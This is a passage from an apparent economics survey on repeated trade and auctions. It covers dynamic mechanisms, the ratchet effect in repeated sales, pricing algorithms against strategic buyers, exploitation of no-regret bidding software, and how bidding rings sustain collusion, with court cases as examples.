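Each trader then gains 1/12 a round on average, after the fee. Paying is hardest when there is no trade, because the trader then pays 1/12 only for the chance to continue. This is worthwhile if 1/12 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12, which means δ ≥ ½. The threshold doesn't depend on the distribution of values, because the fee always equals the average future gain per round.

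With a known last round, a trader would refuse to pay the fee in that round if there were no trade. The two could still trade at a fixed price of ½ whenever both wanted to, which is worth 1/16 per round to each on average. Refusing to trade at all is also an equilibrium, since neither can trade alone, so the threat of no trade gives them something to lose near the end. One round at the fixed price is worth less than the fee of 1/12, but two rounds are worth more, so traders who don't discount can trade efficiently until the last two rounds and use the fixed price in those.

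The weakness of this arrangement is that the bank must be willing to absorb unlimited debts or deposits. Its balance rises when there is little trade and falls when there is a lot, and Athey and Miller prove that the balance eventually exceeds any limit.

Without a bank, the traders' payments have to balance exactly in every round, and fully efficient trade is impossible however patient they are. Honesty requires the seller to receive more than the buyer pays, and the difference depends on both values together, so fees that depend only on one trader's value can't always cover it. For evenly spread values, the best the traders can do, whether they meet once or forever, is to trade at a fixed price of ½, which captures 75% of the possible gains.

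Traders come close to full efficiency with a bank that lends only up to a limit. They trade efficiently while the balance is far from its limits and give up some trade when it is near a limit. They capture 90.1% of the possible gains with a discount factor of 0.67 and 98.9% with a discount factor of 0.95.

These limits arise partly because honesty has to be optimal for every value the other trader might have. Athey and Miller point out that if honesty only has to be optimal on average over those values, patient traders can trade efficiently without a bank. But then a trader who learns something about the other's value may have a reason to lie.

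Values that persist from one meeting to the next make trade harder. In *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015) find that efficient, voluntary trade without subsidies requires the traders' expectations about the future to be similar enough. This limits how persistent values can be and how much traders can privately know about how their values will change. Meeting more often doesn't necessarily help, even where greater patience would. Traders who meet daily instead of monthly wait less for the next trade, but their values also change less between meetings.

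### Future play in place of money

People who can't pay each other can still reward and punish each other through their later actions. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, study endless games without a planner, in which players with changing private information make public reports and then choose their actions. They look for equilibria in which everyone reports truthfully in every round, whatever has happened before.

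They show that, for very patient players, the problem reduces to a set of one-round games with payments, where changes in a player's continuation value take the place of the payments. This works only if a given change is worth the same to a player whatever they privately know today, as money would be. The condition holds because patient players care mostly about the distant future, when today's private information no longer matters.

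When each player's payoff depends only on their own private information, and that information is independent of the others', patient players who must report truthfully can still achieve almost all the payoffs they could achieve otherwise. The exception concerns punishments, which can be harsher if players are allowed to withhold information during them. The players need some evidence of who has deviated, but they don't need quotas or tests of past reports.

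Truthful equilibria do not always exist. In an example from the 2013 draft by Hörner and colleagues, retold here with two doors, one player knows which door hides a prize, and the other guards one of the doors. The first player wins by opening the prize door when it is unguarded. A player who reported the location honestly would never win, while one who ignored that knowledge and chose at random would win a quarter of the time. Future play can't reward honesty here, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Any reward would come at the guard's expense, and honesty creates no joint gain to make up for it.

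### Ruling out the bad equilibria

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, people may settle on another one. In the daily second-price auction for the microscope, where each team's value is 2 or 10, one team could always bid 10 and the other always 0. The first team always wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 10 to win, so it can't gain by bidding more. This is a Nash equilibrium with any number of rounds, even though the microscope often goes to the team that values it less.

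Csóka and Viczián (2026) explain in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* that Athey and Segal's mechanism avoids bad equilibria with two people, but not always with three or more. If people repeatedly rule out strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another, they may rule out every efficient outcome.

An alternative, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, gives each person a fixed amount plus the change their reports make to the group's expected total payoff. An honest person's reports change that total by zero on average, whatever the others report, so honesty guarantees the fixed amount. In equilibrium nobody accepts less than their fixed amount, and nobody can get more because the fixed amounts add up to the most the group can expect. For two teams with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each is guaranteed ⅓ per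 day.

In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues conclude that all Nash equilibria give the same payoffs and that groups can't gain by colluding. The guarantee doesn't depend on future rounds, so it holds even when players know which round is last, but someone has to enforce the payments.

Research on repeated implementation examines when a planner can make every equilibrium produce the outcome she wants. It usually assumes that the participants know each other's preferences but the planner does not. In a single round, her rule for choosing outcomes has to satisfy a condition called Maskin monotonicity. If she would choose an option in one situation, and it has not fallen in anybody's ranking in a second situation, she must choose it there too. Otherwise everyone could pretend to be in the first situation, and nobody would have a reason to object. Without payments,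 giving the microscope to the team that needs it more fails this condition, because each team prefers having the microscope whether it is worth 2 or 10 to them.

Lee and Sabourian (2011) show in *Efficient Repeated Implementation* that an endless game removes this obstacle. With minor qualifications, a planner can make every equilibrium produce her plan in every round if and only if the plan is efficient. If a participant objects, she can set the rules for later rounds so that they can secure the average payoff the plan promised them. Nobody then accepts less than that, and because the plan is efficient, nobody can get more without someone else getting less.

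*Repeated Nash Implementation* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2017) extends Maskin's condition to finite and endless games with any discount factor. The extended condition is necessary and almost sufficient. In a known last round, the planner can't reward an objection later, so her plan for that round has to satisfy Maskin's original condition. Without money, then, she can't guarantee on the last day that the microscope goes to the team that needs it more, even if the two teams know each other's values.

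## A seller who learns from the same buyer's choices

When a seller sets each price after seeing what the same buyer has already bought, the buyer has a reason to hide a high value in every round except the last. This is the opposite of most of the cases so far, in which an honest report was hardest to get in the last round.

### Two days with one laboratory

Suppose a company rents out a microscope by the day, and only one laboratory wants it. A day's use is worth either 3 or 1 to the lab, with equal probability, and the value is the same every day. Only the lab knows the value. Each morning the company names a price, and the lab accepts or refuses. An honest lab accepts any price up to its value.

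With only one day, the owner charges 3 and earns 1.5 on average, since charging 1 would earn only 1. A lab with a value of 3 accepts, because its choice can't affect a later price.

Now suppose there are two days, the lab doesn't discount, and the owner asks for 2 on the first day. Only a high-value lab would pay that, so a lab that accepts gains 1 today and faces a price of 3 tomorrow. If it refuses and the owner concludes that its value is 1, it can rent for 1 tomorrow and gain 2. By the same reasoning, a lab that expects the price to fall to 1 after it refuses will refuse any first price above 1. Economists call this the ratchet effect and also study it in regulated firms, which may hold back in a good year because the regulator would raise next year's target.

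But if a high-value lab always refused, the owner would learn nothing from a refusal and would still charge 3 on the second day. In equilibrium, a high-value lab therefore accepts half the time. After a refusal, the owner puts the chance of a high value at one in three, so she expects to earn the same whether she charges 3 or 1. With a first price above 1, she can earn at most 2.25 on average over the two days. She earns 2.5 on average by charging 1 on the first day, when the lab accepts whatever its value, and 3 on the second.

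With three or more days, the lab doesn't need to randomize on the early days. The owner will charge 1 tomorrow even if she learns nothing today, so a high-value lab can refuse any price above 1 today and still gain 2 tomorrow. The owner therefore charges 1 every day until the last, when she charges 3, and she earns 10.5 over ten days.

A lab that discounts the future gives up its secret more easily. Call the two possible values H and L. With one more day to come, a high-value lab will reveal itself by accepting a price p if

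H − p ≥ δ × (H − L).

For the microscope, the price can be at most 3 − 2δ, which is 2 if δ is ½. With n more days to come, the right side becomes (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × (H − L). The left side is less than H − L for any price above L, so once the sum in brackets reaches 1, no price above L satisfies the inequality. The sum reaches 1 with two more days to come if the discount factor is 0.9, and with three if it is 0.6. If δ is below ½, the sum never reaches 1.

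### Low prices until close to the end

Hart and Tirole (1988) analyzed this kind of relationship in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, and Buehler, Epper and colleagues (2024) restate the result for rentals in *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships*. If the discount factor exceeds ½ and the relationship is long, the seller charges the low value until close to the end. Klaus Schmidt (1993) extended the result to any finite list of possible values. The price is the lowest value on the list in all but a fixed number of final rounds, however long the relationship lasts.

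If the relationship has no last round, the owner may never reach the day when the lab is honest. When the chance of another day is always above ½, charging 1 forever is an equilibrium, because a high-value lab would refuse any higher price.

The lab's secrecy costs the owner money but makes use of the microscope more efficient. At a price of 1, the lab uses it every day, which is the first-best outcome. On the last day, when the lab chooses honestly, the price is 3, so a low-value lab does not use the microscope and welfare is 0.5 below the first-best.

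### What a promise about prices is worth

If the owner can commit to a price of 3 for all ten days, the lab's choices no longer affect later prices. The lab is therefore honest every day, just as bidders were in daily second-price auctions that ignored past bids. The owner earns 15 instead of 10.5, but a low-value lab now never uses the microscope.

The seller could not earn more by adjusting her prices than by repeating the best single-round price. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) generalizes a 1984 proof of this by David Baron and David Besanko. If some way of adjusting prices did earn more, she could offer a randomly chosen round of that arrangement as a single sale, and it would earn more than the best single sale, which is impossible.

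In Devanur and colleagues' example, a fishmonger offers one customer a fresh fish every day. The customer's value is fixed and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best price for a single day is ½, which earns ¼ on average. Over two days, a fishmonger who can commit to future prices charges ½ each day and earns 0.5. Without commitment, the fishmonger would want to cut the price to ¼ after a refusal, so a customer with a value just above ½ would wait. In equilibrium, the first price is 0.3. A customer with a value of at least 0.6 buys on the first day and pays 0.6 on the second. A customer with a lower value refuses on the first day, and the price stays at 0.3. A customer with a value of 0.5, for example, then buys on the second day. The fishmonger earns 0.45 over the two days.

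The seller loses much more from being unable to commit when the relationship is long. With commitment, she earns n/4 over n days. Without it, her total revenue stays below a fixed amount however large n is, because the buyer's lowest possible value is zero.

Devanur and colleagues also consider a partial promise in which the seller agrees never to raise the price after a purchase. Phone companies make a promise like this when they sell two-year contracts. A promise never to lower the price would be harder to keep, since both sides may gain from a cut after a refusal. With the partial promise, the seller still earns 0.45 over two days. Over n days, when n is large, the seller earns about √(n/2). That is 7 for 100 days and 71 for 10,000 days, compared with 25 and 2,500 under full commitment. Customers no longer fear that buying will raise the price, but they still hope it will fall if they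 wait.

If the fishmonger makes the partial promise and the game stops at random, the game has many equilibria. In one kind, the fishmonger earns only about ten times as much from a relationship that lasts 100 times as long on average. In another, she earns almost as much as with full commitment, because she has a reputation for lowering prices very slowly. If she ever cut prices faster, the customer would expect them to collapse and would wait to buy.

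According to Liang's lecture note *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a seller without commitment earns less from renting a durable good than from selling it. A buyer who owns the good doesn't have to worry about later prices. If the seller cannot recognize returning customers, renting earns as much as it would with commitment, so she could earn more by keeping no records of who has rented from her.

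### A new value every day

These problems arise because today's choice reveals tomorrow's value. If the values are independent, a seller who can commit may use the second day to reward honesty on the first. Suppose the lab's value is 1 or 2 each day, with equal chances. A price of either 1 or 2 earns the owner 1 a day on average. Over two days, she can offer these terms instead:

| Claim on day 1 | Price on day 1 | Price on day 2 |
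|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

A lab whose first value is 2 gains 0.5 on the first day and an average of 0.5 on the second if it is honest. If it claims 1, it gains 1 on the first day and nothing on the second. Its total gain is 1 either way, so it has no reason to lie. The owner earns 2.25 instead of 2. The reward costs her nothing because both prices earn the same on the second day.

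*Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) works out the best mechanism of this kind when the buyer must not lose money in any round. The buyer pays its full value for what it gets in every round except possibly the last. For some distributions of values, the seller can earn many times as much with such a mechanism as by charging the best single-round price every round.

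### A seller who does not know the odds

The owner knew that the lab's value was either 3 or 1, but a website selling advertising space may have no idea what a view is worth to an advertiser. Many of its auctions attract only one bidder, so it has no rival bids to learn from and must instead learn from whether the advertiser accepts or rejects each price.

A buyer can easily fool an ordinary learning algorithm by refusing high prices. Suppose an ad view is worth 0.5 to an advertiser that refuses every price above 0.05. The algorithm will settle on 0.05. By the usual standard it has done well, because no other fixed price would have earned more from those decisions. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, therefore define strategic regret as the difference between what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer and what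 the seller actually earns. The seller commits to a pricing rule announced in advance, so the remaining difficulty is that the seller doesn't know the buyer's value.

They prove that for any pricing rule there is a buyer against whom the seller loses at least one twelfth of the sum of the buyer's discount weights. If the buyer doesn't discount, each of T rounds has a weight of 1, so the seller loses at least T/12, an average of at least 1/12 per round however large T is. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.99, the weights add up to at most 100, so the bound is at most about 8 however long the game lasts.

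The proof again treats a randomly chosen round as a single sale, this time with each round's probability proportional to the buyer's discount weight. A buyer can always imitate one with a different value, so reporting the true value must be optimal in that sale. No such sale can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer, because if the price rose with the buyer's value, the buyer would claim a lower value.

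A simple rule can work when the buyer is impatient. Under Amin and colleagues' rule, the seller starts at a price of 1, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. For 10,000 rounds, their formula sets each cut at about 1%. An advertiser with a value of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 will wait until the price is about 8% below that value and then buy in every round. The seller loses about 480 of a possible 5,000. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes another method, which begins with a phase of random prices. A false answer then costs the buyer little only in the few rounds when the price is close to the buyer's value.

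*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that rules that only lower the price must lose at least on the order of √T. It presents a better rule, which repeats the same price for several rounds after a refusal. This discourages false refusals because a buyer who wants a lower price has to go without the good for longer. With a discount factor of 0.75, the same gain in every round after eight lost rounds is worth, in total, only 0.4 times as much as that gain in a single round today.

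### When the seller does not know the number of rounds

These rules use the number of rounds to decide how far to lower a price or how long to repeat it, but an advertising exchange usually doesn't know how long a buyer will stay. *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017) finds that simple adaptations of the rules to an unknown number of rounds do worse, and that some lose a constant amount in every round.

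The problem is clearest for a seller who searches by halving. She first offers a price of ½, then never goes below it after a purchase or above it after a refusal. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.51 and its discount factor is 0.9. If it accepts ½, its total gain is at most 0.1. If it refuses ½ and then ¼, every later price is at most ¼, and its total gain is at least 2.1. After these two lies, the seller loses at least 0.26 in every round for as long as the buyer stays. A seller who knew the number of rounds could limit this loss by using smaller price cuts in longer games, but a single rule for games of every length cannot do this.

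The solution is to return to prices that the buyer has refused. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) analyzes one such rule, which works in phases. In each phase, the seller raises the price in equal steps from the last price the buyer accepted. When the buyer refuses a price, the seller repeats it for a few rounds as a penalty. She then offers the last accepted price for many rounds. The buyer's choices in those rounds don't affect later prices, so the buyer is honest. The next phase starts from that price with smaller steps.

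| Phase | Size of step | Length of the long stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 256 |
| 5 | 1/65,536 | 65,536 |

In each phase, the size of the step times the length of the stretch is 1, so each phase costs the seller roughly the same small amount. The phases grow so quickly that a sixth phase would last over four billion rounds. The total loss is therefore of order log log T, which hardly grows as T increases. For a buyer with a value of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.75, Drutsa's bound on the loss over 65,536 rounds is 48, out of a possible 32,768.

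No rule can make the seller's loss grow more slowly than order log log T, even when the buyer is honest and the number of rounds is known. Not knowing the number of rounds therefore doesn't make her loss grow any faster. But it does force her to use a stranger rule that repeats refused prices, which Drutsa admits a buyer may find confusing. The seller also needs some idea of the buyer's patience, because the number of penalty rounds depends on it. At a discount factor of 0.95, the standard version needs 72 penalty rounds.

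Drutsa also constructs a rule under which the price never falls. It starts at zero, and buying at the current price commits the seller to ask for more next time. A buyer who would not pay the next price refuses the current one, even though it is below the buyer's value. After the penalty rounds, the seller holds the price for many rounds, and the buyer starts buying again. This rule uses the ratchet effect by announcing in advance how much a purchase will raise the price. Its loss is also of order log log T, provided the buyer's discount factor is above about 0.62. Less patient buyers might accept the current price even when they would refuse the next one. *Weakly Consistent Optimal Pricing Algorithms in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyer* (Drutsa, 2018) shows that never lowering prices is nearly necessary for rules that don't go back on what a refusal or purchase has settled.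 *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2020) extends the log log T bound to several bidders.

All these results require an impatient buyer. Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, estimated how much advertisers in a large Asian app store care about later auctions, and found a discount factor of zero for the vast majority. This is encouraging for sellers, but the estimate comes from one market where advertisers compete for each keyword. An advertiser with no rivals has more to gain by understating its value. Amin and colleagues, however, cite earlier evidence of strategic bidding in search advertising.

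### Buyers who don't look ahead

In a laboratory experiment by Buehler and colleagues, where each buyer and seller interacted for ten periods, many buyers accepted prices that revealed their value. When sellers rented out a good and could not commit, only 39% of high-value buyers refused such prices, while 90% of sellers raised the price after a purchase. Average prices still roughly followed the predicted pattern, staying nearly flat and then rising toward the end. But when sellers could commit, only 21% of those renting out the good charged a high price throughout, and commitment mattered less than the theory predicts.

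*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who cannot commit to future prices and doesn't know whether the buyer looks ahead. A naive buyer accepts any price up to the buyer's value for the good, while a sophisticated one also considers later prices. In the fishmonger's two-day game, a seller who faces only naive buyers can start at 4/7, cut the price to 2/7 after a refusal and earn 0.57. If more than about 63% of buyers are sophisticated, she earns more by starting low and raising the price after a purchase.

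Adding a few naive buyers to a population of only sophisticated ones lowers the seller's revenue below 0.45. A refusal is now more convincing because it could come from a naive buyer who really does have a low value, so sophisticated buyers refuse more often.

In an endless game the effect can be reversed. If all buyers are sophisticated, values can be as low as zero and the discount factor is at least ½, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the good away every day. This equilibrium breaks down if even a few buyers are naive, because the seller can then earn money by charging a positive price. Patel and colleagues show that in a natural family of other equilibria, the seller earns at least a fixed share of what it would earn with commitment, however rare naive buyers are. These equilibria also exist without naive buyers, so the prediction that the seller earns nothing depends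 partly on which equilibrium one considers plausible.

### Buyers who use learning algorithms

Many advertisers now leave their bidding to software that learns from past auctions. Such software is usually designed to have no regret, meaning that its average payoff eventually at least matches that of the best fixed bidding strategy in hindsight. In 2018, Mark Braverman and colleagues showed that this does not protect the buyer, because a seller who knows that the buyer uses one of several standard no-regret algorithms can take almost everything the buyer would gain. These algorithms favor bids that have done well on average so far. The seller can therefore make high bids profitable for a while and then worsen the terms, and the software will keep bidding high until the average payoff from those bids falls enough.

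A bidding algorithm is strategically robust if a seller can't exploit it to earn more per round, in the long run, than the best single-round mechanism would. A buyer could achieve this by always bidding zero, but would rarely win anything. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a broad class of simple learning algorithms into bidding algorithms that are robust and also have no regret.

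They describe a bidding strategy by how often it makes each possible bid. After each auction, the algorithm receives the rate at which the buyer's payoff would have changed if it had made each bid slightly more often. In these terms, the seller's extra revenue is at most how far the algorithm falls short of always bidding zero, and a good learning algorithm keeps that shortfall small. Cai and colleagues also give an example in which the buyer does better than every fixed strategy and the seller still earns too much, so having no regret in the ordinary sense is not enough to limit the seller's revenue.

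Their result covers one buyer in repeated first-price auctions, including a buyer who doesn't know how its values are distributed. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, independently proves a similar result for several bidders who know their distributions. In Zhao's result, the seller may change the type of auction every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bidder can avoid paying by bidding zero.

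The protection is much better in long games. With one buyer, T rounds and K possible bids, the seller's extra revenue is at most of order √(T log K). If values are at most 1 and there are 100 possible bids, this bound is about 21 over 100 rounds, ignoring constant factors, or 21% of the most the goods could be worth in total. Over a million rounds it is about 2,100, or 0.2%.

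## Bidders who meet in auction after auction

A buyer who faces a seller alone can lower later prices by hiding how much it is willing to pay. Buyers who meet in every auction can also lower the current price by agreeing not to compete. Economists call a group that does this a bidding ring.

Members of a bidding ring have to tell each other honestly how much they value the object, so that it goes to the member who values it most. They also have to deceive the seller, who expects real competition. Future auctions make both possible, because a member who exaggerates its value to the ring or outbids the agreed winner gains today but loses the others' cooperation later. Members who care more about later auctions can therefore trust each other more, which gives the seller less reason to trust their bids.

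### Taking turns at a price near zero

Suppose two bidders meet in every auction, and everybody knows the object is always worth 1 to each of them. The seller uses a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. If they meet only once, both bid 1 and neither gains anything. If they meet forever, they can take turns winning, with the winner bidding one cent and the other bidding nothing.

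The bidder who is supposed to lose today could bid two cents and gain almost 1. After that the two would compete in every auction and earn nothing. If it holds back, it gains 1 tomorrow, nothing the day after, 1 the day after that, and so on. Holding back is worthwhile if

δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1,

or δ ≥ 0.62. The bidders need less patience if both bid one cent every time and the auctioneer breaks the tie by lot. Each then has an even chance today as well, and the threshold falls to ½.

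Now suppose both bidders know that the tenth auction is the last. The one who is supposed to lose it can't be punished later for bidding, so both bid 1. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth auction and to each one before it, so the ring fails from the first auction. Private values don't prevent this, because a first-price auction still has only one equilibrium, as Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues (2020) note in *Collusive Market Allocations*.

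In a second-price auction, one bidder can bid 1 and the other 0. Like the bids of 10 and 0 for the microscope, these bids are an equilibrium even in a single auction. The bidders can therefore take turns winning through all ten auctions, including the last, however impatient they are, and the seller earns nothing. A high bid deters the rival in both formats, but the winner has to pay that bid only in a first-price auction. *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions* (Zhang, 2022) credits Robinson with first pointing out, in 1985, that this makes first-price auctions harder to rig.

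One second-price auction at the end of a series can sustain a bidding ring in the first-price auctions before it. The bidder who is supposed to hold back in the last first-price auction wins the second-price auction only if they do so. If the bidders don't discount, cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next auction, so holding back is only just optimal. As in the finite folk theorem, the ring survives because the last round has more than one equilibrium.

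A seller might try to prevent this with a reserve price, the lowest price she will accept. Iossa and colleagues write that a second-price auction has a single equilibrium if the reserve excludes some of the possible values. This result seems to require at least three bidders. With two, one can bid the maximum whenever its value exceeds the reserve, and the other can bid exactly the reserve. The second bidder then wins only when the first bidder's value does not exceed the reserve, and neither gains by changing its bids.

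### What a ring has to find out

Usually the members don't know each other's values. Suppose each bidder's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, anew in every auction, and the seller sets no reserve price. The ring then has the director's problem of sharing a microscope without money, with the added difficulty that nobody can stop the member who should lose from bidding.

| Arrangement between two bidders | Average gain per bidder in each auction | Share of full collusion |
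|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.167 | 50% |
| Taking turns | 0.250 | 75% |
| Full collusion, in which the higher value always wins for almost nothing | 0.333 | 100% |

Taking turns wastes value and is harder to enforce than before. A bidder with a value near 1 can gain almost 1 by cheating today, but a turn is worth only ½ on average, and the bidder would still earn 0.167 in each later auction under competition. Under the formulas of Iossa and colleagues, the bidders now need a discount factor of at least 0.91.

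Payments between members would solve much of this. In Zhang's model, the members tell each other their values before the auction, and the winner compensates the losers afterwards. With two members, the winner pays the loser (1 + 2w)/6, where w is the loser's value, so it never pays more than ½. If their values are 0.8 and 0.4, the first wins the auction at a price of zero and pays the second 0.3. Nobody can force the winner to pay, but a discount factor of ¾ is enough to make it willing to do so.

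When the bidders' patience is ½ or below, the ring gains nothing. They can't sustain even a small reduction in price, because a small reduction brings a small gain, which leaves them with little to lose, and they can then enforce only an even smaller reduction. Larger rings need more patience. A ring of ten gains nothing below 0.9.

Court records show how rings have made such payments. Zhang describes a North Carolina electrical contractor, A-A-A, which won a rigged contract at Raleigh–Durham Airport in July 1979. The company paid the other conspirators the following May, after finishing the work and receiving its final payment. In Oklahoma, Broce Construction won all four contracts to repave parts of Interstate 35 and subcontracted the northernmost sections to Metropolitan Enterprises, which had protected its bids.

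### Future favors in place of money

A bidding ring that avoids payments between members can reward those who report honestly by letting them win later auctions. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 1999; journal version 2001) shows that such favors can achieve full collusion when there are only a few possible costs or values. The ring shifts business between equally efficient members, so the favors cause no loss of efficiency.

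A simple rule shows how this can work. Suppose each of two bidders values the object at either 2 or 10, with equal probability. If they claim different values, the bidder who claims 10 wins, and the other has priority from the next auction on. If they claim the same value, the bidder with priority wins and keeps priority.

With a discount factor of 0.9, having priority in the next auction is worth about 4.9 today. Claiming 10 instead of 2 raises a bidder's chance of winning today by 0.5 but lowers its chance of having priority in the next auction by 0.5, which lowers its expected future payoff by about 2.5. The claim raises today's expected payoff by 1 for a bidder with a value of 2 and by 5 for a bidder with a value of 10, so both report honestly. The object always goes to a bidder with the highest value, and each bidder's average payoff is 4 per auction, compared with 2 under competition.

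If the discount factor is at least 0.86, the threat of permanent competition is enough to stop a bidder who values the object at 10 from bidding after losing a tie. Getting honest reports alone is easier and would require a discount factor of only ½.

When values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, exact ties almost never happen. Aoyagi (2003), in *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions*, gives a scheme for two bidders that works without them:

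- Before each auction, both report their values to a coordinator, who tells the bidder with the higher value to bid the reserve price and the other to stay out.
- After a win, the ring may switch to a phase in which the other bidder has first claim on the object. The chance of a switch rises with the value the winner reported.
- The phase lasts a fixed number of auctions, and then the ring returns to comparing reports.

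Exaggerating makes a bidder more likely to win today but also more likely to have to wait afterwards. While one bidder has first claim, neither can gain by lying. With no reserve price, each bidder averages 0.295, which is 88.6% of the payoff from full collusion. The scheme is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.95. Each member earns 0.333 when the ring compares reports and 0.25 when it doesn't, so the ring must compare them slightly more than half the time.

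The 88.6% figure is specific to this scheme and does not rise as bidders become more patient. A patient ring could in principle do better by using the promised-utility mechanism of Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, with the added threat of competition to keep members from bidding out of turn. When there are a limited number of possible values, *Efficient collusion in repeated auctions with communication* (Aoyagi, 2007) gives conditions under which a ring can collude fully.

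### Rings that never talk

Banning conversation between bidders doesn't necessarily stop them from colluding. In another version of Aoyagi's scheme, bidders report their values through their bids. Everybody bids within a few cents of the reserve price, and a slightly higher bid stands for a higher value. When the seller announces the winning bid, she also reveals the winner's report to the others. The ring loses only those few cents, so it can come as close as it likes to what it would earn by talking.

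In 2004, Andrzej Skrzypacz and Hugo Hopenhayn showed that members of a bidding ring can do better than they would by taking turns, even if they never communicate. Zhang explains that temporarily excluding some bidders works as an implicit payment to the others. Such a ring falls short of full collusion but gets closer as it gains members.

Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions*, improves on turn-taking for two bidders who cannot communicate, pay each other or use a shared random device. The bidder whose turn it is takes the object only if they value it above a threshold.

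A version with the single token from the karma scheme is easy to solve. The holder either bids two cents, wins and gives up the token, or stays out and keeps it. The other bidder always bids one cent and wins when the holder stays out. A very patient holder bids when its value is above about 0.23. Each bidder then averages 0.295, almost exactly what Aoyagi's ring earns with a coordinator, so talking adds very little, at least in this case.

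Colluding bidders who can't talk still have to settle who wins first. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* studies bidders who see only who won in the past, and whose strategies can't treat them differently until they have distinguished themselves by winning. This restriction limits what impatient bidders can achieve, but sufficiently patient bidders can overcome it.

All these schemes assume that values change from one auction to the next. Athey and Bagwell (2004), in *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, study firms whose costs persist. A firm with low costs this year probably has low costs next year too, so giving next year's contract to its rival wastes more than it would if costs changed. The firm also has more reason to overstate its costs, because rivals who believe its costs are high price less aggressively. If costs never change and their distribution has a common regular shape,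 patient firms do best to share the market equally at the highest price customers will pay, without reporting their costs. To an outsider, their prices and market shares then look completely rigid.

### A reputation for bidding high

A bidder can sometimes suppress competition alone when the object, such as an oil field, is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only partial information about its value. Winning then suggests that the other bidders' information pointed to a lower value. A bidder who ignores this tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

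Suppose two bidders each learn a number between 0 and 1, and the field is worth the sum of the two numbers. In a second-price auction, the bidders are in equilibrium if each bids twice its own number. On average, the price is then 0.67 and each bidder gains 0.17.

But it is also an equilibrium for A to bid its own number plus 1 and for B to bid only its own number. A always wins and pays B's number, so the price averages 0.5. B could win only by paying A's number plus 1, which is at least as much as the field is worth. A now gains 0.5 on average and B gains nothing.

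Sushil Bikhchandani's *Reputation in repeated second-price auctions* (1988) examines a series of such auctions in which one of the two bidders has a reputation for bidding aggressively. The seller's revenue is much lower than in models of a single auction. Like the chain store, the aggressive bidder benefits because its rival expects a fight. This reputation is cheaper to maintain than the chain store's because a high bid in a second-price auction costs nothing extra unless the rival also bids high. In the example above, the seller would not benefit if the bidders knew which auction was last, because the lopsided bids are an equilibrium even in that auction.

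*Private Information in Sequential Common-Value* studies an endless series of first-price auctions in which only one bidder knows the object's value. The other eventually learns the value from the informed bidder's bids. If both are patient, the seller collects nearly the whole value, and the uninformed bidder does relatively better than the informed one. If each bidder has private information, however, both may submit the same low bid, which reveals nothing about what they know.

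### How documented rings began and ended

The Oregon timber ring seems to have started without a meeting. According to court records cited by Iossa and colleagues, bidders for US Forest Service timber had been in a bidding war. On June 2, 1967, Vernon Morgan was surprised that nobody bid against him at a small sale. He decided "to experiment", and later that day he did not bid against Freres, another buyer. Freres won its sale for only slightly more than the appraised price. Both later became defendants in a federal case decided in 1975.

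One firm has to move first to start a bidding ring, and courts have doubted that any firm would take the risk. In 2018, the judge in the AT&T–Time Warner merger case found it implausible that a company would put such blind faith in its chief competitor. Iossa and colleagues reply that starting a ring is profitable whenever the ring could survive. In their first-price model, the firm that moves first gives up only the modest profit it expected from one competitive auction. Once the ring is running, a member that holds back gives up much more, because it could take a contract at the ring's high price. A firm willing to make that larger sacrifice to keep the ring going would therefore make the smaller one to start it.

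Other rings shared out customers in advance. Members of the European industrial tubes cartel divided up key customers and quoted artificially high prices to those assigned to another member. In a French case, suppliers to bakers signed and dated road maps that sometimes divided their territories street by street.

In Mexico, four companies rigged government purchases of insulin. Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues (2023) describe the ring in *Coordination in the Fight Against Collusion*. Separate purchasing divisions held first-price auctions with the same reserve price. The designated winner bid at or just below that price, and the other three bid slightly more. Because there were many similar auctions, the four companies could take turns winning.

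The government had set no end date for buying insulin, so the companies could not reason backward from a last auction. The ring ended when the government removed restrictions on who could bid and moved the purchases to a central authority. This was an outside intervention, like the federal case in Oregon, so neither ring shows whether collusion unravels before a known end.

### What the seller can do, and what it costs

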